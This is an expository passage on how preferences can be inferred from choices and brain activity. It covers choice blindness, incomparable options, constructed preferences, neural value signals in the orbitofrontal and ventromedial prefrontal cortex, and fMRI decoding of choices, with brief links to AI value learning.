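In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed the swap at once in about 13 per cent of these trials. Including people who said later that they had suspected something raises the detection rate to at most 26 per cent.

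The others explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by mentioning features that the face they had chosen didn't have. One man said he liked earrings, though the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any. This is called choice blindness, and it is a problem for observers who ask people to explain their preferences, because a fluent explanation may be an interpretation of what the person thinks they did.

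The false feedback can also influence later choices. In a 2014 study by Johansson and colleagues, people who had accepted a swapped face were more likely to choose it when they saw the pair again. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues reported in 2018 that similar false feedback on a political survey shifted people's attitudes, and that the shift was still measurable a week later. A shift that lasts a week shows more than a wish to seem consistent in front of the experimenter, but it may not be permanent. Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals limit this influence by using only a person's first reaction to a brief prompt, although even that reaction may be a new preference.

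### Options that a person does not rank

Someone may also neither prefer one of two options nor be indifferent between them. Economists call a ranking complete if, for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent. A utility function requires completeness because it gives each option a number, and for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal.

Suppose a woman has offers to work as a vet in the country or as a violinist in a city orchestra. She understands both jobs well and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, a small improvement to one should settle the matter. Two £10 notes are equally good, for example, and adding a penny to one makes it the better option. But an extra £500 a year for the vet's job might leave her just as undecided. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. Write $A$ for the vet's job, $A^+$ for the same job with the extra pay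 and $B$ for the orchestra. Indifference would require

$$u(A) = u(B), \qquad u(A^+) > u(A),$$

so $A^+$ would have to be better than $B$. Since she doesn't prefer $A^+$ to $B$, she wasn't indifferent between $A$ and $B$.

One explanation is that the values involved are incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures them. She might score job $A$ at 8 for security and 4 for beauty, $B$ at 4 and 8, and $A^+$ at 8.1 and 4. If she prefers one job to another only when it is at least as good in both respects and better in one, she prefers $A^+$ to $A$ but can't rank either against $B$. Someone else might weigh security against beauty and use the same scores to rank all three jobs.

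The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that such options can still be comparable. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she compares Mozart with a very bad painter, who is clearly less creative. Suppose the painter improves in small steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. Chang thinks that no single small step could make two comparable artists incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. Yet neither seems better, and the small-improvement argument shows that they aren't equal. She concludes that they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Her critics doubt the premise about small steps, since the same kind of reasoning would prove that removing hairs one at a time never makes a man bald.

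The vet's job may also be better or worse for the woman without her knowing which. In Chang's reply, someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and finds that neither is better, but that they aren't equally good either. Making the tea slightly more fragrant might not make it better than the coffee, and it is hard to see what fact about their own taste this person is missing. The reply is less convincing for jobs, because nobody can try out twenty years in an orchestra before deciding.

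Choices alone can't easily show that a preference is missing, because a person who has to choose will pick something. Suppose the woman picks $A^+$ over $A$ 99 per cent of the time and picks each of them over $B$ about half the time. The logit model can't explain this, because if $A$ and $B$ have equal utility, it predicts that she will also pick $A^+$ over $B$ 99 per cent of the time. But she might have a complete ranking every day, with a liking for country life that rises and falls and affects both versions of the vet's job equally. Her choices would then look the same as if she couldn't rank either version against $B$. Letting her answer "I can't rank them" would help, if the observer trusts her to distinguish that from not having decided yet.

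*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises AI researchers for assuming completeness when they fit a single reward function to a person. It suggests representing preferences with several numbers per option, or with a range, so that some pairs can remain unranked. It argues that learning a reward function suits only narrow tasks where people are willing to trade off their values. A delivery driver may readily trade time for fuel, but the woman with two job offers may have no set rate at which she would trade security for music.

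### Discovery or construction

Plott accepted that people often choose inconsistently at first, but thought they had underlying preferences. In his "discovered preference hypothesis" of 1996, people respond impulsively when a task is unfamiliar. With practice, feedback and a reason to care, they learn what they want and choose more consistently. Eventually they also take account of how other people will choose.

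The fall in preference reversals with experience supports him. So does a 2003 study by the economist John List at a sports memorabilia market. He gave people one of two small gifts of similar value and offered to exchange it for the other. Inexperienced people mostly kept the gift they received, while experienced dealers exchanged theirs nearly half the time, as expected if the random gift didn't influence their preference. Fudenberg and colleagues mention a similar defence of standard economics, that enough experience may give people relatively fixed preferences for common goods.

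People can also become more consistent without discovering a preference, if their first answer is arbitrary and they stick to it, as Ariely and colleagues propose. A better test is whether people who start from different answers end up giving the same one. Ariely and colleagues ran such a test with 132 people, who heard an unpleasant noise and then said how little money they would accept to hear it again. People who had first considered a payment of 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and people who had first considered 10 cents asked for about 40. Hearing the noise more did not remove the difference. This is evidence against the idea that people were discovering a preference, but Yoon and colleagues report that Maniadis, Tufano and List failed to replicate one of the noise experiments in 2014.

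The constructivist evidence is strongest for cash values, for options that people find almost equally attractive, and for faces they have seen for a few seconds. It doesn't suggest that every preference is this easy to influence. The students with high social security numbers still preferred the better wine, and an arbitrary number probably wouldn't make the man walking home prefer being robbed. The evidence for stable preferences comes mainly from familiar goods, comparisons within one kind of product, and tasks that people can repeat with feedback.

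Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that people construct their preferences, but think they do so from reasons and values, which an observer could try to learn instead. The woman with two job offers may be sure that the orchestra would be more beautiful and the vet's job more secure, even if she has no settled ranking of the two jobs. Plott's hypothesis helps least with a decision like hers, because she will probably make it only once. If she picks the orchestra and is still glad ten years later, she may have discovered what she already wanted, or she may have come to want it by living that life.

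## How the brain represents the value of options

A woman who has never considered what a bottle of wine is worth can still name a price within seconds. Her brain may retrieve a value or build one on the spot. To study how the brain values options, neuroscientists use choices or bids to estimate an option's subjective value, which is how much it is worth to a particular person or animal. They then look for brain activity that rises and falls with the estimate. Much of this work concerns two adjoining regions low in the frontal lobes: the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), just above the eyes, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), closer to the midline.

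### What each method measures

The most precise method is to lower a thin electrode into the brain and count the electrical pulses, or spikes, of a single neuron. This requires surgery, so most such recordings in studies of value come from monkeys. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) needs no surgery and covers the whole brain, but it measures changes in blood oxygen, which lag a few seconds behind neural activity. Rolls (2021) points out in *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* that fMRI also averages over tens of thousands of neurons at a time. If half of them fire more for better options and half fire less, the average may not change.

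Some people with epilepsy have electrodes in their brains so that surgeons can find where their seizures begin. Each contact on an electrode picks up the combined activity of the neurons around it, with much finer timing than fMRI. Researchers can ask these patients to make choices but cannot decide where the electrodes go.

### Neurons that follow a monkey's tastes

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, recorded 931 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex while monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. If a monkey choosing between one drop of grape juice and three drops of apple juice picks each equally often, a drop of grape is worth three times as much to it as a drop of apple. The activity of 54 per cent of the neurons varied with the offers. Fewer than 5 per cent responded to where the offers appeared or how the monkey moved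 to make its choice.

Some of these neurons, called offer value cells, respond to the value of one of the juices on offer, whichever juice the monkey takes. Chosen juice cells respond to which juice it takes. Chosen value cells respond to the value of the juice it takes, so they would fire equally for one drop of grape and three drops of apple, which differ in taste and volume but are worth the same to the monkey.

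If an animal gives every juice a fixed value and chooses the juice with the higher value, it can't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex*, found that value responses typically stay the same when the other juice on offer changes, as this kind of consistency would require.

Experiments on appetite help show that such neurons respond to value and not just to taste. Rolls reports that when a monkey has drunk its fill of glucose, many OFC neurons stop responding to glucose but still respond to blackcurrant juice. Neurons in the primary taste cortex, an earlier stage of processing, keep responding to glucose. The monkey can still taste the sugar but no longer wants it. In *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021) had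 monkeys choose between bundles of two rewards. The monkeys tired of one reward faster than the other, and as their choices shifted, the responses of OFC neurons shifted too.

### Value signals in people

*The valuation system* (Bartra, McGuire and Kable, 2013) combined 206 fMRI studies, with 3,857 participants in total. Of the 200 studies that found activity increasing with value somewhere in the brain, 112 found it in the vmPFC. Of the 77 that found activity decreasing with value, 12 found it in the vmPFC. The striatum, a structure deep in the brain, showed a similar imbalance. The vmPFC and the front of the striatum responded to money as well as to rewards such as food, both when people made decisions and when they received the outcomes.

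These figures count studies that reported an effect, so they don't measure how strong the signals are. Bartra and colleagues also explain how brain activity can correlate with value without representing it. Suppose a region responds strongly to winning £10 and to losing £10, but not to an outcome of £0. Its activity will rise as value rises in an experiment with only wins, and fall as value rises in one with only losses. Across the studies, the front of the insula and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex (dmPFC), which is higher up the midline than the vmPFC, showed both patterns. These regions may respond to how exciting or important an outcome is, whether good or bad.

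In *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making*, Shih, Yu and colleagues (2023) recorded from 166 electrode contacts in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) of 20 epilepsy patients. The patients bid up to 200 New Taiwan dollars (about \$6.70) for snacks in an auction designed to reward honest bids. At some OFC contacts, activity rose with the patient's bid for the current snack. At others it tracked the bid for the previous snack, and at only a few did it track both. Across all the brain areas studied, only about 30 per cent of recording sites carried a significant value signal, and these sites were scattered.

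The patients also tended to bid more after a high bid, although the snacks came in random order. Most of the 35 healthy people who did the same task showed this effect too. It resembles the influence of irrelevant numbers on prices that Ariely and colleagues reported. Each bid is a single number, so an observer who has only the bids will find it harder to separate liking for the current snack from the leftover effect of the previous bid. The recordings show separate traces of the two, but they don't establish that a bid without the leftover effect would be the person's real valuation.

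Many neuroscientists think that the brain puts all options on one scale, or "common currency", so it can compare a meal with a concert. Ugazio, Grueschow and colleagues (2021), in *Neuro-computational foundations of moral preferences*, tested whether this scale covers human lives. In one task, 25 students chose between 20 Swiss francs today and up to 120 francs after a delay of up to 180 days. In the other, they decided whether to end a coma patient's life support and use the patient's organs to save up to ten people. The patient's criminal record ranged from no crimes to serial murder, and it reduced the value students placed on the patient's life much as a delay reduces the value of money.

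Activity in the vmPFC followed the value of the money, while activity in the right temporo-parietal junction, towards the back of the brain, followed the value of the lives. Ugazio and colleagues conclude that the brain uses at least partly distinct signals for the two kinds of value. They acknowledge that the tasks differed in other ways, since only one was about other people. Still, a signal found in studies using snacks and money may leave out some of what a person cares about.

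### Changing a choice with a current

A neuron's activity can rise with value without affecting the choice. To find out whether OFC neurons affect the choice, researchers have to change the neurons' activity. This is difficult because the neurons for different juices are mixed together, so an electric current excites both groups.

Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, got around this by using the way neurons adapt to the range of values on offer. Under the rule described in *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, an offer value cell's firing rate is a linear function of value, with a slope inversely proportional to the range. Conen and Padoa-Schioppa (2019), in *Partial adaptation to the value range*, later found that the adaptation is incomplete, but full adaptation is easier to calculate.

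Suppose neurons can add up to 20 spikes a second, and offers of juice A are worth up to 4 units while offers of juice B are worth up to 10. A neuron for A then adds 5 spikes per unit of value, and a neuron for B adds 2. If the rest of the brain only compared spikes, a monkey would choose an offer of A worth 4 over an offer of B worth 9, because A would add 20 spikes and B only 18. Monkeys don't make this mistake, and their preferences stay the same when the range changes, so the decision circuit must correct for the neurons' adaptation to the range. If a weak current then adds 4 spikes a second to both groups, the corrected signal rises by 0.8 units for A and 2 for B, so the current should push the monkey towards B.

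As predicted, a current of 50 microamps biased the monkeys towards the juice with the wider range. In another experiment, the two offers appeared one after the other, and a strong current during one offer biased the monkeys towards the other. A current of 125 microamps during the second offer also made their choices more erratic.

Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, then tried currents of only 5 to 15 microamps. Leaving aside a small effect of the order of the offers, they described the monkeys' choices by

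$$P(\text{chooses B}) = \Phi\!\left(\eta\left[\ln\frac{q_B}{q_A} - \ln\rho\right]\right),$$

where $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the amounts on offer and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The relative value $\rho$ is the number of drops of B that the monkey considers equal to one drop of A, and $\eta$ measures how consistently it chooses. In 49 sessions with the current on during the first offer, neither number changed much. In 42 sessions with the current on during the second offer, when the monkey could first compare the two, $\eta$ fell and $\rho$ stayed about the same.

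For example, with $\rho = 3$ and $\eta = 4$, a monkey chooses four drops of B over one drop of A 88 per cent of the time. If $\eta$ drops to 3, it does so 81 per cent of the time, although it values the juices the same as before. The current therefore affected the monkey's ability to act on its preference but not the preference itself. Observers who have only behavioural data separate the two by assuming a model of the noise.

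In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) switched off the corresponding area in mice, and the animals' choices between juices became erratic. Ballesta and colleagues explain that the mice fell back on routines such as repeating the last choice or always licking on the same side. An animal can evidently keep choosing without these neurons, but its choices are then a much poorer guide to what it wants.

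### Options nobody has tried

Unlike the monkeys, which knew their juices well, the woman deciding between work as a vet and a place in an orchestra has to evaluate a life she has never led.

In 2013, Helen Barron, Raymond Dolan and Timothy Behrens asked people about foods they had never eaten but whose ingredients they knew, such as tea jelly. Neurons usually respond less when something activates them twice in quick succession, and fMRI can detect the drop. If imagining tea jelly activates the neurons for tea, those neurons should respond less to tea straight afterwards. The researchers found this effect in the medial prefrontal cortex and in the hippocampus, which is important for memory. People seem to have imagined the new food by recalling its ingredients together, and then judged what they imagined.

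A year later, Roland Benoit, Karl Szpunar and Daniel Schacter had people imagine events involving familiar people and places. Activity in the vmPFC tracked how pleasant the imagined event was, even after accounting for how much participants liked the people and places in it. Someone may like her dentist and the beach but not want to meet her dentist there. Armstrong's scheme adds up judgements that each concern one respect, so it would need extra partial preferences for such combinations.

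Evidence from brain damage is consistent with this. *Under construction* (Vaidya and Fellows, 2020) reviews studies of people with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, which includes the vmPFC and OFC. Their judgements are still reliable but are based on different information from other people's. When choosing between political candidates, they gave less weight than other people to how competent a candidate looked, and about the same weight to attractiveness. In another experiment, they chose well between unfamiliar objects when they could add up the values of the objects' features, but badly when the value depended on a combination of features, as when a red handle is good on a round object and bad on a square one.

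Cross, Webb and O’Doherty (2025), in *Is the whole the sum of its parts?*, studied combinations of ordinary goods. Fourteen people bid for foods, household trinkets and pairs of these, and then made over 900 choices each during three days of scanning. They valued a pair at less than the sum of its parts. On average,

$$v_{\text{pair}} = 0.83 + 0.73\,v_1 + 0.73\,v_2,$$

so two items worth \$4 each came to \$6.67 together. The discount was largest for two of the same item, as one would expect if a second bag of crisps adds less than the first.

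Cross and colleagues found no region that dealt only with pairs or only with single items. In several prefrontal regions, a statistical model trained to predict the value of single items from brain activity could also predict the value of pairs, and vice versa. The same network therefore seems to evaluate both single items and combinations. This fits the idea that the brain first works out what an option is as a whole and then judges its value.

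Another account gives the OFC a larger part in the first of these steps. In 2014, Robert Wilson, Yuji Takahashi, Geoffrey Schoenbaum and Yael Niv proposed that the OFC holds a map of the task, which tracks what situation the animal is in and what could follow, including facts the animal can't see. In 2012, Joshua Jones, Schoenbaum and colleagues had reported an experiment with rats suggesting something similar. The rats first heard one sound followed by another, with no food. Later, the second sound came with food. Ordinary rats then looked for food when they heard the first sound, even though it had never come with food. Rats with the OFC switched off ignored the first sound but still responded to the second, so they could use a value they had learned directly but not one they had to infer.

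If this account is right, activity in the OFC depends on an animal's world model as well as on what it wants. A value signal for the alley would be equally low for a man who expects robbers there and a man who dislikes the smell. To tell the two men apart, someone would have to find the activity that represents the robbers.

### Comparing the options

Once the brain has a value for each of two options, the simplest way to choose is to subtract one value from the other. In *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019) showed monkeys two options in turn. When the second appeared, many orbitofrontal neurons responded to the difference in value between the options. This difference could supply the drift in the drift-diffusion model.

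People produce similar signals when they choose for someone else. In *The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex computes task-invariant relative subjective value*, Piva, Velnoskey and colleagues (2019) had 20 people choose between smaller payments soon and larger payments later, both for themselves and for another participant. They paired patient people with impatient ones and first taught each what the other would choose. Another 21 people chose between risky payments. The more the value of the chosen option exceeded that of the other, the higher activity was in the vmPFC and the lower it was in the dmPFC, whether people were choosing for themselves or for someone else. A value signal in a person's brain may therefore reflect what they think someone else would like.

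The comparison can also change the values themselves. Neurons can only fire so fast, so they can't use one fixed scale for everything from a sandwich to a house. Under divisive normalisation, each option's signal is its value divided by a total that includes the other options:

$$R_i = K\,\frac{V_i}{\sigma + \sum_j V_j}.$$

Here $V_i$ is the value of option $i$, $K$ sets the maximum firing rate, and $\sigma$ is a constant. Suppose $K$ is 100 and $\sigma$ is 2, and a diner is choosing between soup worth 10 and salad worth 8. The restaurant then also offers a sandwich worth 5.

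| | Soup | Salad | Sandwich | Soup minus salad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dishes | 50 | 40 | | 10 |
| Three dishes | 40 | 32 | 20 | 8 |

The order stays the same, but the gap between soup and salad shrinks. If the diner chooses by the logit rule with a precision of 0.1, she picks soup 73 per cent of the time when only soup and salad are on the menu. When the sandwich is there too, soup makes up 69 per cent of the times she picks either soup or salad. An observer who didn't know about normalisation might conclude that she likes soup less than before.

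Researchers disagree about how much normalisation affects choices. In 2013, Kenway Louie, Mel Khaw and Paul Glimcher reported that a more valuable third option made people and monkeys less accurate at choosing between the best two. Sebastian Gluth and colleagues repeated the human experiment in 2020 and did not find the effect. The evidence for normalised brain signals is stronger, though it varies by region. Studies of monkeys have found that in the parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the brain, the signal for an option changes when there is another option elsewhere. In the OFC, the recent history of rewards seems to matter more.

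Cross and colleagues found that activity in the human vmPFC tracked the value of an item or pair relative to others of its kind more closely than its price in dollars. Single foods drew an average bid of \$3.34 and pairs of foods \$5.96. A \$6 bid is therefore 0.8 standard deviations above average for a single food but almost exactly average for a pair. The vmPFC would respond more to the single food, although the person would pay the same for either. Single items and pairs came in random order, so the scale must have changed from one trial to the next. Inferring prices from this activity would require knowing what the person was comparing the option with.

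Recordings can also show where a comparison goes wrong. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* reports that monkeys chose less accurately when they saw two juices in turn than when they saw both at once. They also favoured the second offer and took their preferred juice too often. Recordings from the OFC showed that these effects arose at different stages of the decision, and that the loss of accuracy came from weaker signals for the value of the offers. This kind of detail about a planner's errors can't be determined from choices alone. But calling these effects errors assumes that the choices made with both juices in view show what the monkey really prefers.

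### Liking, wanting and habit

So far, "value" has meant whatever number best predicts a choice. Several processes can drive a choice, and they sometimes conflict. The smoker at the pub may enjoy his cigarette, crave it, light it out of habit, or think smoking would be good for him on the whole. Only the last resembles a total comparative evaluation, but all four can affect what he does.

The psychologist Kent Berridge showed that enjoying something and being driven to seek it depend on partly separate systems in the brain. He measured enjoyment, or "liking", from animals' faces, since rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Rats that had lost almost all the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain no longer sought food and would have starved, but they still licked their lips at sugar. When researchers raised dopamine activity, rats worked harder for sugar without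 showing more enjoyment. Berridge calls this drive "wanting", in quotation marks, because it can conflict with what a person wants in the ordinary sense. For example, an addict may crave a drug he no longer enjoys and wishes he could give up.

Habits involve another kind of value, which an animal learns from experience and then stores. In a standard model, an action with the stored value $Q$ that leads to a reward $r$ gets the new value

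$$Q + \alpha(r - Q),$$

where the learning rate $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Suppose the man who dreads the alley was once mugged there, and its stored value is −10. A friend convinces him that it is now safe. A value that he works out from his world model changes immediately, to 4, and beats the road's 3. The stored value changes only when he walks there. If $\alpha$ is 0.2 and each safe walk is worth 4, he will need twelve walks before the alley's stored value passes 3. In the meantime he may avoid a route that he himself judges to be better.

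People seem to use both stored values and values they work out by thinking through consequences. In a 2011 experiment by Nathaniel Daw and colleagues, each of two initial options usually led to its own second stage but sometimes led to the other option's. If a reward follows one of these rare switches, someone relying on stored values will repeat the initial choice, while someone who thinks through the consequences will change it, because the other option is more likely to lead back to the reward. People's choices and fMRI signals in the striatum both reflected a mixture of the two kinds of value.

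In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, a paper about AI systems that would learn human values, Sotala (2016) proposes a way to tell which of these signals reflects what people value. Sotala argues that rankings of options are not enough for learning values because they ignore what goes on inside a person. For example, in one test, three-year-olds get the treats on whichever tray they don't point to. Many keep pointing to the tray with five treats and receiving two. A model based only on their choices would imply that they prefer fewer treats.

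Sotala borrows a distinction from reinforcement learning, in which a reward is good in itself and a state has value if it tends to lead to rewards. People form concepts that group situations with similar prospects of reward. These concepts acquire a pleasant or unpleasant feeling, or affect, which may be how the brain records their value. On this account, human values are concepts that carry such feelings and that people come to value for their own sake.

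Affect behaves in some ways as this proposal requires. Rats normally dislike very salty water, but when they are short of salt they both "want" and "like" it, and they "want" it before they have tasted it in that state. Affect also spreads from one situation to those that lead to it. A person who avoids the zoo for fear of snakes may come to dread any occasion when someone might suggest going there.

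A difficulty in both examples is that if affect encodes what people value, the man's dread of the alley is one of his values, and so is the dread of a conversation that might turn to the zoo. Sotala leaves out things that people "want" but don't "like", such as compulsions, because they seem less important to us, and calls this choice a preliminary conjecture. The choice is also a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Berridge's experiments can distinguish a craving from a pleasure, but they can't determine which of them an observer should count as the person's preference.

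### The case against stored values

Some researchers doubt that the brain uses values when it makes ordinary choices. In 2011, Ivo Vlaev, Nick Chater, Neil Stewart and Gordon Brown contrasted two extremes. In a "value-first" theory, the brain gives each option a value and picks the option with the highest value. In a "comparison-only" theory, it compares the options directly, for instance on price and distance, and may never give any of them a value.

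One reason to take the second view seriously is that people's valuations depend so much on what they have just experienced. In a 2009 study by Vlaev and colleagues, the amount people would pay to avoid electric shocks depended heavily on how painful the recent shocks had been and how much cash they had just received. If people looked up a stored price for pain, neither should have mattered so much.

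Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv went further in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)* (2021), which questioned whether the brain represents economic value at all. They accept that the activity of many neurons correlates with estimates of value. But value also correlates with attention, excitement and expectations about what will happen next, so neurons that represent any of these will seem to represent value. They also argue that an animal can learn which actions to take without learning the value of its options.

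Suppose a rat becomes more likely to press a lever when it gives more pellets than the recent average, and less likely when it gives fewer. It will learn to press a lever that gives 2 pellets over one that gives 1. It would learn the same tendencies from levers that gave 102 and 101, because only the difference from the average matters. The rat behaves as though it valued one lever more, but nothing in its brain records how good either lever is.

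The stimulation experiments are the best evidence against the view that OFC neurons merely reflect excitement. If that view were right, adding spikes should not push a monkey towards the juice with the wider range, as the value account predicts it will. Ballesta and colleagues noted in 2022 that no one had yet produced causal evidence for the rival theories, including those without an explicit comparison of values. The satiety experiments also support the value account, since the signal for a juice falls as the monkey tires of it, although the juice is the same. Both stimulation studies come from a single laboratory and involve a few monkeys choosing between juices, so they provide little evidence about how people choose jobs.

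The findings of Cross and colleagues from 2025 partly support both sides. The same patterns of activity predicted the value of both single goods and pairs, which is hard to explain if the brain only applies separate rules to separate kinds of choice. But activity in the vmPFC changed its scale from trial to trial, so it was not the fixed list of values that Hayden and Niv reject. A signal that the brain builds when needed and scales to the available options would fit most of the results on both sides.

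Even if the critics are right, people could still have preferences, because comparing two options does not require assigning a number to each, but they might not have a utility function. Suppose someone rates three jobs from 1 to 3 for pay, hours and interest, and prefers whichever of two jobs scores higher in more of these respects. Job A scores 3, 2 and 1, job B scores 2, 1 and 3, and job C scores 1, 3 and 2. She prefers A to B for its pay and hours, B to C for its pay and interest, and C to A for its hours and interest. She can give good reasons for each preference, but assigning a single value to each job could not reproduce all three preferences, so a neuroscientist would not find such values in her brain.

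## Reading preferences from brain recordings

A brain signal can help an observer identify a person's preferences if it rises and falls with what the person would choose, even if the brain builds the signal on the spot and rescales it for each set of options. Decoding means predicting a choice or a mental quantity from recorded brain activity with a fitted statistical model. Researchers have used it to predict what people would eat, buy or give money to. When there are two possible answers, decoders based on brain scans are usually right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

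### Training and testing a decoder

*Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices* (Smith, Bernheim and colleagues, 2013) tests whether brain activity recorded while people aren't choosing can predict their choices. Economists would like such a method for goods that nobody buys, such as an unpolluted coast. Hungry volunteers lay in an fMRI scanner and looked at pictures of 100 snacks. They knew they would have to eat some of one snack afterwards, but not that they would get to choose. Outside the scanner, they then chose between pairs of the snacks, and had an even chance of having to eat something they had picked. Eight of the 35 volunteers moved their heads too much, which left 27 for the analysis.

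The scanner divided each person's grey matter into about 45,000 small cubes, called voxels. For a pair of snacks A and B, let $d_v$ be the response of voxel $v$ to A minus its response to B. The decoder is the logit model with these differences in place of utilities:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\gamma_0 + \sum_v \gamma_v d_v)}}.$$

Suppose only two voxels matter, with weights $\gamma_v$ of 2 and −1, and $\gamma_0$ is zero. If the first voxel responds 0.5 more to A and the second responds 0.2 less, the weighted sum is 1.2, and the decoder gives A a probability of 77 per cent.

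Finding the weights is hard because there are far more voxels than choices. If every voxel's response went up or down at random, about 176 of the 45,000 would match any eight choices perfectly. Smith and colleagues therefore used a method that penalises large weights and sets most of them to zero, which left about 21 voxels on average. To test the decoder only on choices it had not been fitted to, they fitted it to 48 of a person's 50 choices, predicted the other two, and repeated this until they had predicted all 50. Guessing would be right half the time.

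Even this precaution can fail. The first ten people chose between 200 pairs, so most snacks appeared in several pairs, and the decoder was right well over 80 per cent of the time. Smith and colleagues thought this accuracy was implausibly high. With so many voxels, one will happen to respond only to crisps. If a person often picks crisps in the training pairs, the decoder gives that voxel a high weight and predicts crisps in the test pairs too. It can do this by identifying the snack on the screen, without detecting any brain signal that reflects value. For the other 17 people, Smith and colleagues used each snack in only one pair.

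### Predicting choices before anyone chooses

With that correction, the decoder was right 61 per cent of the time, with individual scores ranging from 44 to 76 per cent. Smith and colleagues conclude that the method worked for nine people, who averaged 68 per cent, and failed for the other eight, who averaged 54 per cent. Some of this difference is probably luck. With 50 choices each, chance alone moves a person's score by about seven points either way. If everyone's true rate were 61 per cent, the top nine scores would still average about 66 per cent and the other eight about 56. For the nine, but not the other eight, the decoder was right more often when it was more confident, which is some evidence of a real difference.

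The decoder was also overconfident, assigning an average probability of 73 per cent to the snack it predicted. This matters to an economist who wants to know how many people would buy something, not just which option is more popular.

Two earlier studies had found information about people's later choices in brain activity recorded while they weren't choosing. Tusche, Bode and Haynes (2010), in *Neural Responses to Unattended Products Predict Later Consumer Choices*, scanned people while showing them pictures of cars. One group rated how attractive the cars were, while a second group, who had not yet been asked about the cars, did a task that drew their attention elsewhere. Everyone later said which cars they would be willing to buy. Activity in the insula and the medial prefrontal cortex predicted these answers equally well in both groups. But the answers were hypothetical, and people often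 overstate what they would buy.

In *Choice from Non-Choice*, Levy, Lazzaro and colleagues (2011) first located the parts of each person's striatum and medial prefrontal cortex that responded to the value of lotteries. They then recorded activity there while the person looked at DVDs, CDs, stationery and lotteries, and found that it predicted later real choices between the same items. Because they chose the regions in advance, the decoder had less scope to learn the identity of each item. However, people also made a purchase decision every few trials in the scanner, so they may have been considering whether to buy even when they were only supposed to look. Smith and colleagues report a modestly higher overall success rate on what they consider a harder task.

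### New people, new goods and other senses

A decoder would be more useful if it worked for people who had never made a choice in front of the researchers. Smith and colleagues tested this by averaging brain responses and ratings across a group, and predicting whether the group would rate a new snack above or below the median snack. *Common Sense in Choice* (Shuster and Levy, 2018) instead tested whether a decoder could transfer between sight and hearing. People chose between 10 shekels for certain and lotteries that they either saw on a screen or heard through headphones. The researchers trained a decoder to tell high-value from low-value lotteries presented in one of these ways, then tested it on lotteries presented in the other. The chance level is 50 per cent in every row of the table.

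| What the decoder predicted | People | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| One person's choices between new snacks | 17 | 61% |
| Whether a group liked a new snack more than the middle one | 27 | 73% |
| The same, for people the decoder had not been trained on | 13, after training on 14 others | 60% |
| Whether a lottery's value was high or low, after training on the other sense | 26 | 59% |

Groups are easier to predict than individuals because much of the noise averages out. Most of that advantage disappears when the decoder is used on new people, and the decoder also becomes very overconfident. It gave its predictions an average probability of 80 per cent, but only 60 per cent were right.

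The last figure is slightly inflated because it averages only voxels in the vmPFC that had already passed a test for beating chance. It is still good evidence that part of the signal doesn't depend on how people learn about an option. Other parts of the signal do depend on this. Activity in the auditory cortex tracked the value of lotteries people heard but not of those they saw, so a decoder that relied on it would fail when the lotteries appeared on a screen.

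Larger models may help with transfer. In 2023, Mehdi Azabou and colleagues trained one network on recordings from several monkeys and adapted it to new sessions with little extra data. The network decoded movements, which researchers can observe directly and use to correct it. To decode preferences, researchers would have to train it on choices, bids or ratings instead, and more recordings would not make those a more reliable guide to preferences.

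### Scanning people and asking them

After choosing, the volunteers in the snack experiment also rated how much they liked each snack. They had picked the higher-rated snack in 85 to 90 per cent of their choices, whereas the brain decoder was right 61 per cent of the time. The comparison favours the ratings, because people may have adjusted them to match their choices. Smith and colleagues did not test whether a scan adds anything to what people say, and left that for later work.

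Other studies that made this comparison had mixed results. *Implicit IAT Measures and Neurophysiological fNIRS Markers in Response to High-Engagement Advertising* describes a 2007 experiment by Brian Knutson and colleagues in which brain activity helped predict purchases better than ratings alone. *The role of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex in automatic formation of impression* found that people's reported impressions of a face predicted whom they would choose at a speed-dating event, but activity in the vmPFC and ventral striatum didn't, either alone or combined with the reports.

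Brain activity sometimes forecasts what a crowd will do better than it reveals what one person wants. In *When Brain Beats Behavior* (2017), people in a scanner decided whether to fund real crowdfunding projects. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, and the medial prefrontal cortex predicted each person's decisions, but only accumbens activity also forecast which projects the public went on to fund. PsyPost's *Neuroforecasting new research shows brain activity can predict crowd preferences* reports Alexander Genevsky and his team's explanation that people's quick emotional reactions are often similar, while the slower weighing of memories and circumstances differs between people. If so, accumbens activity forecasts the crowd well because it leaves out much of what is particular to the individual. When a woman's accumbens responds to a project she then declines to fund,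 that response may help forecast the market, but it doesn't show that she secretly wanted to fund the project.

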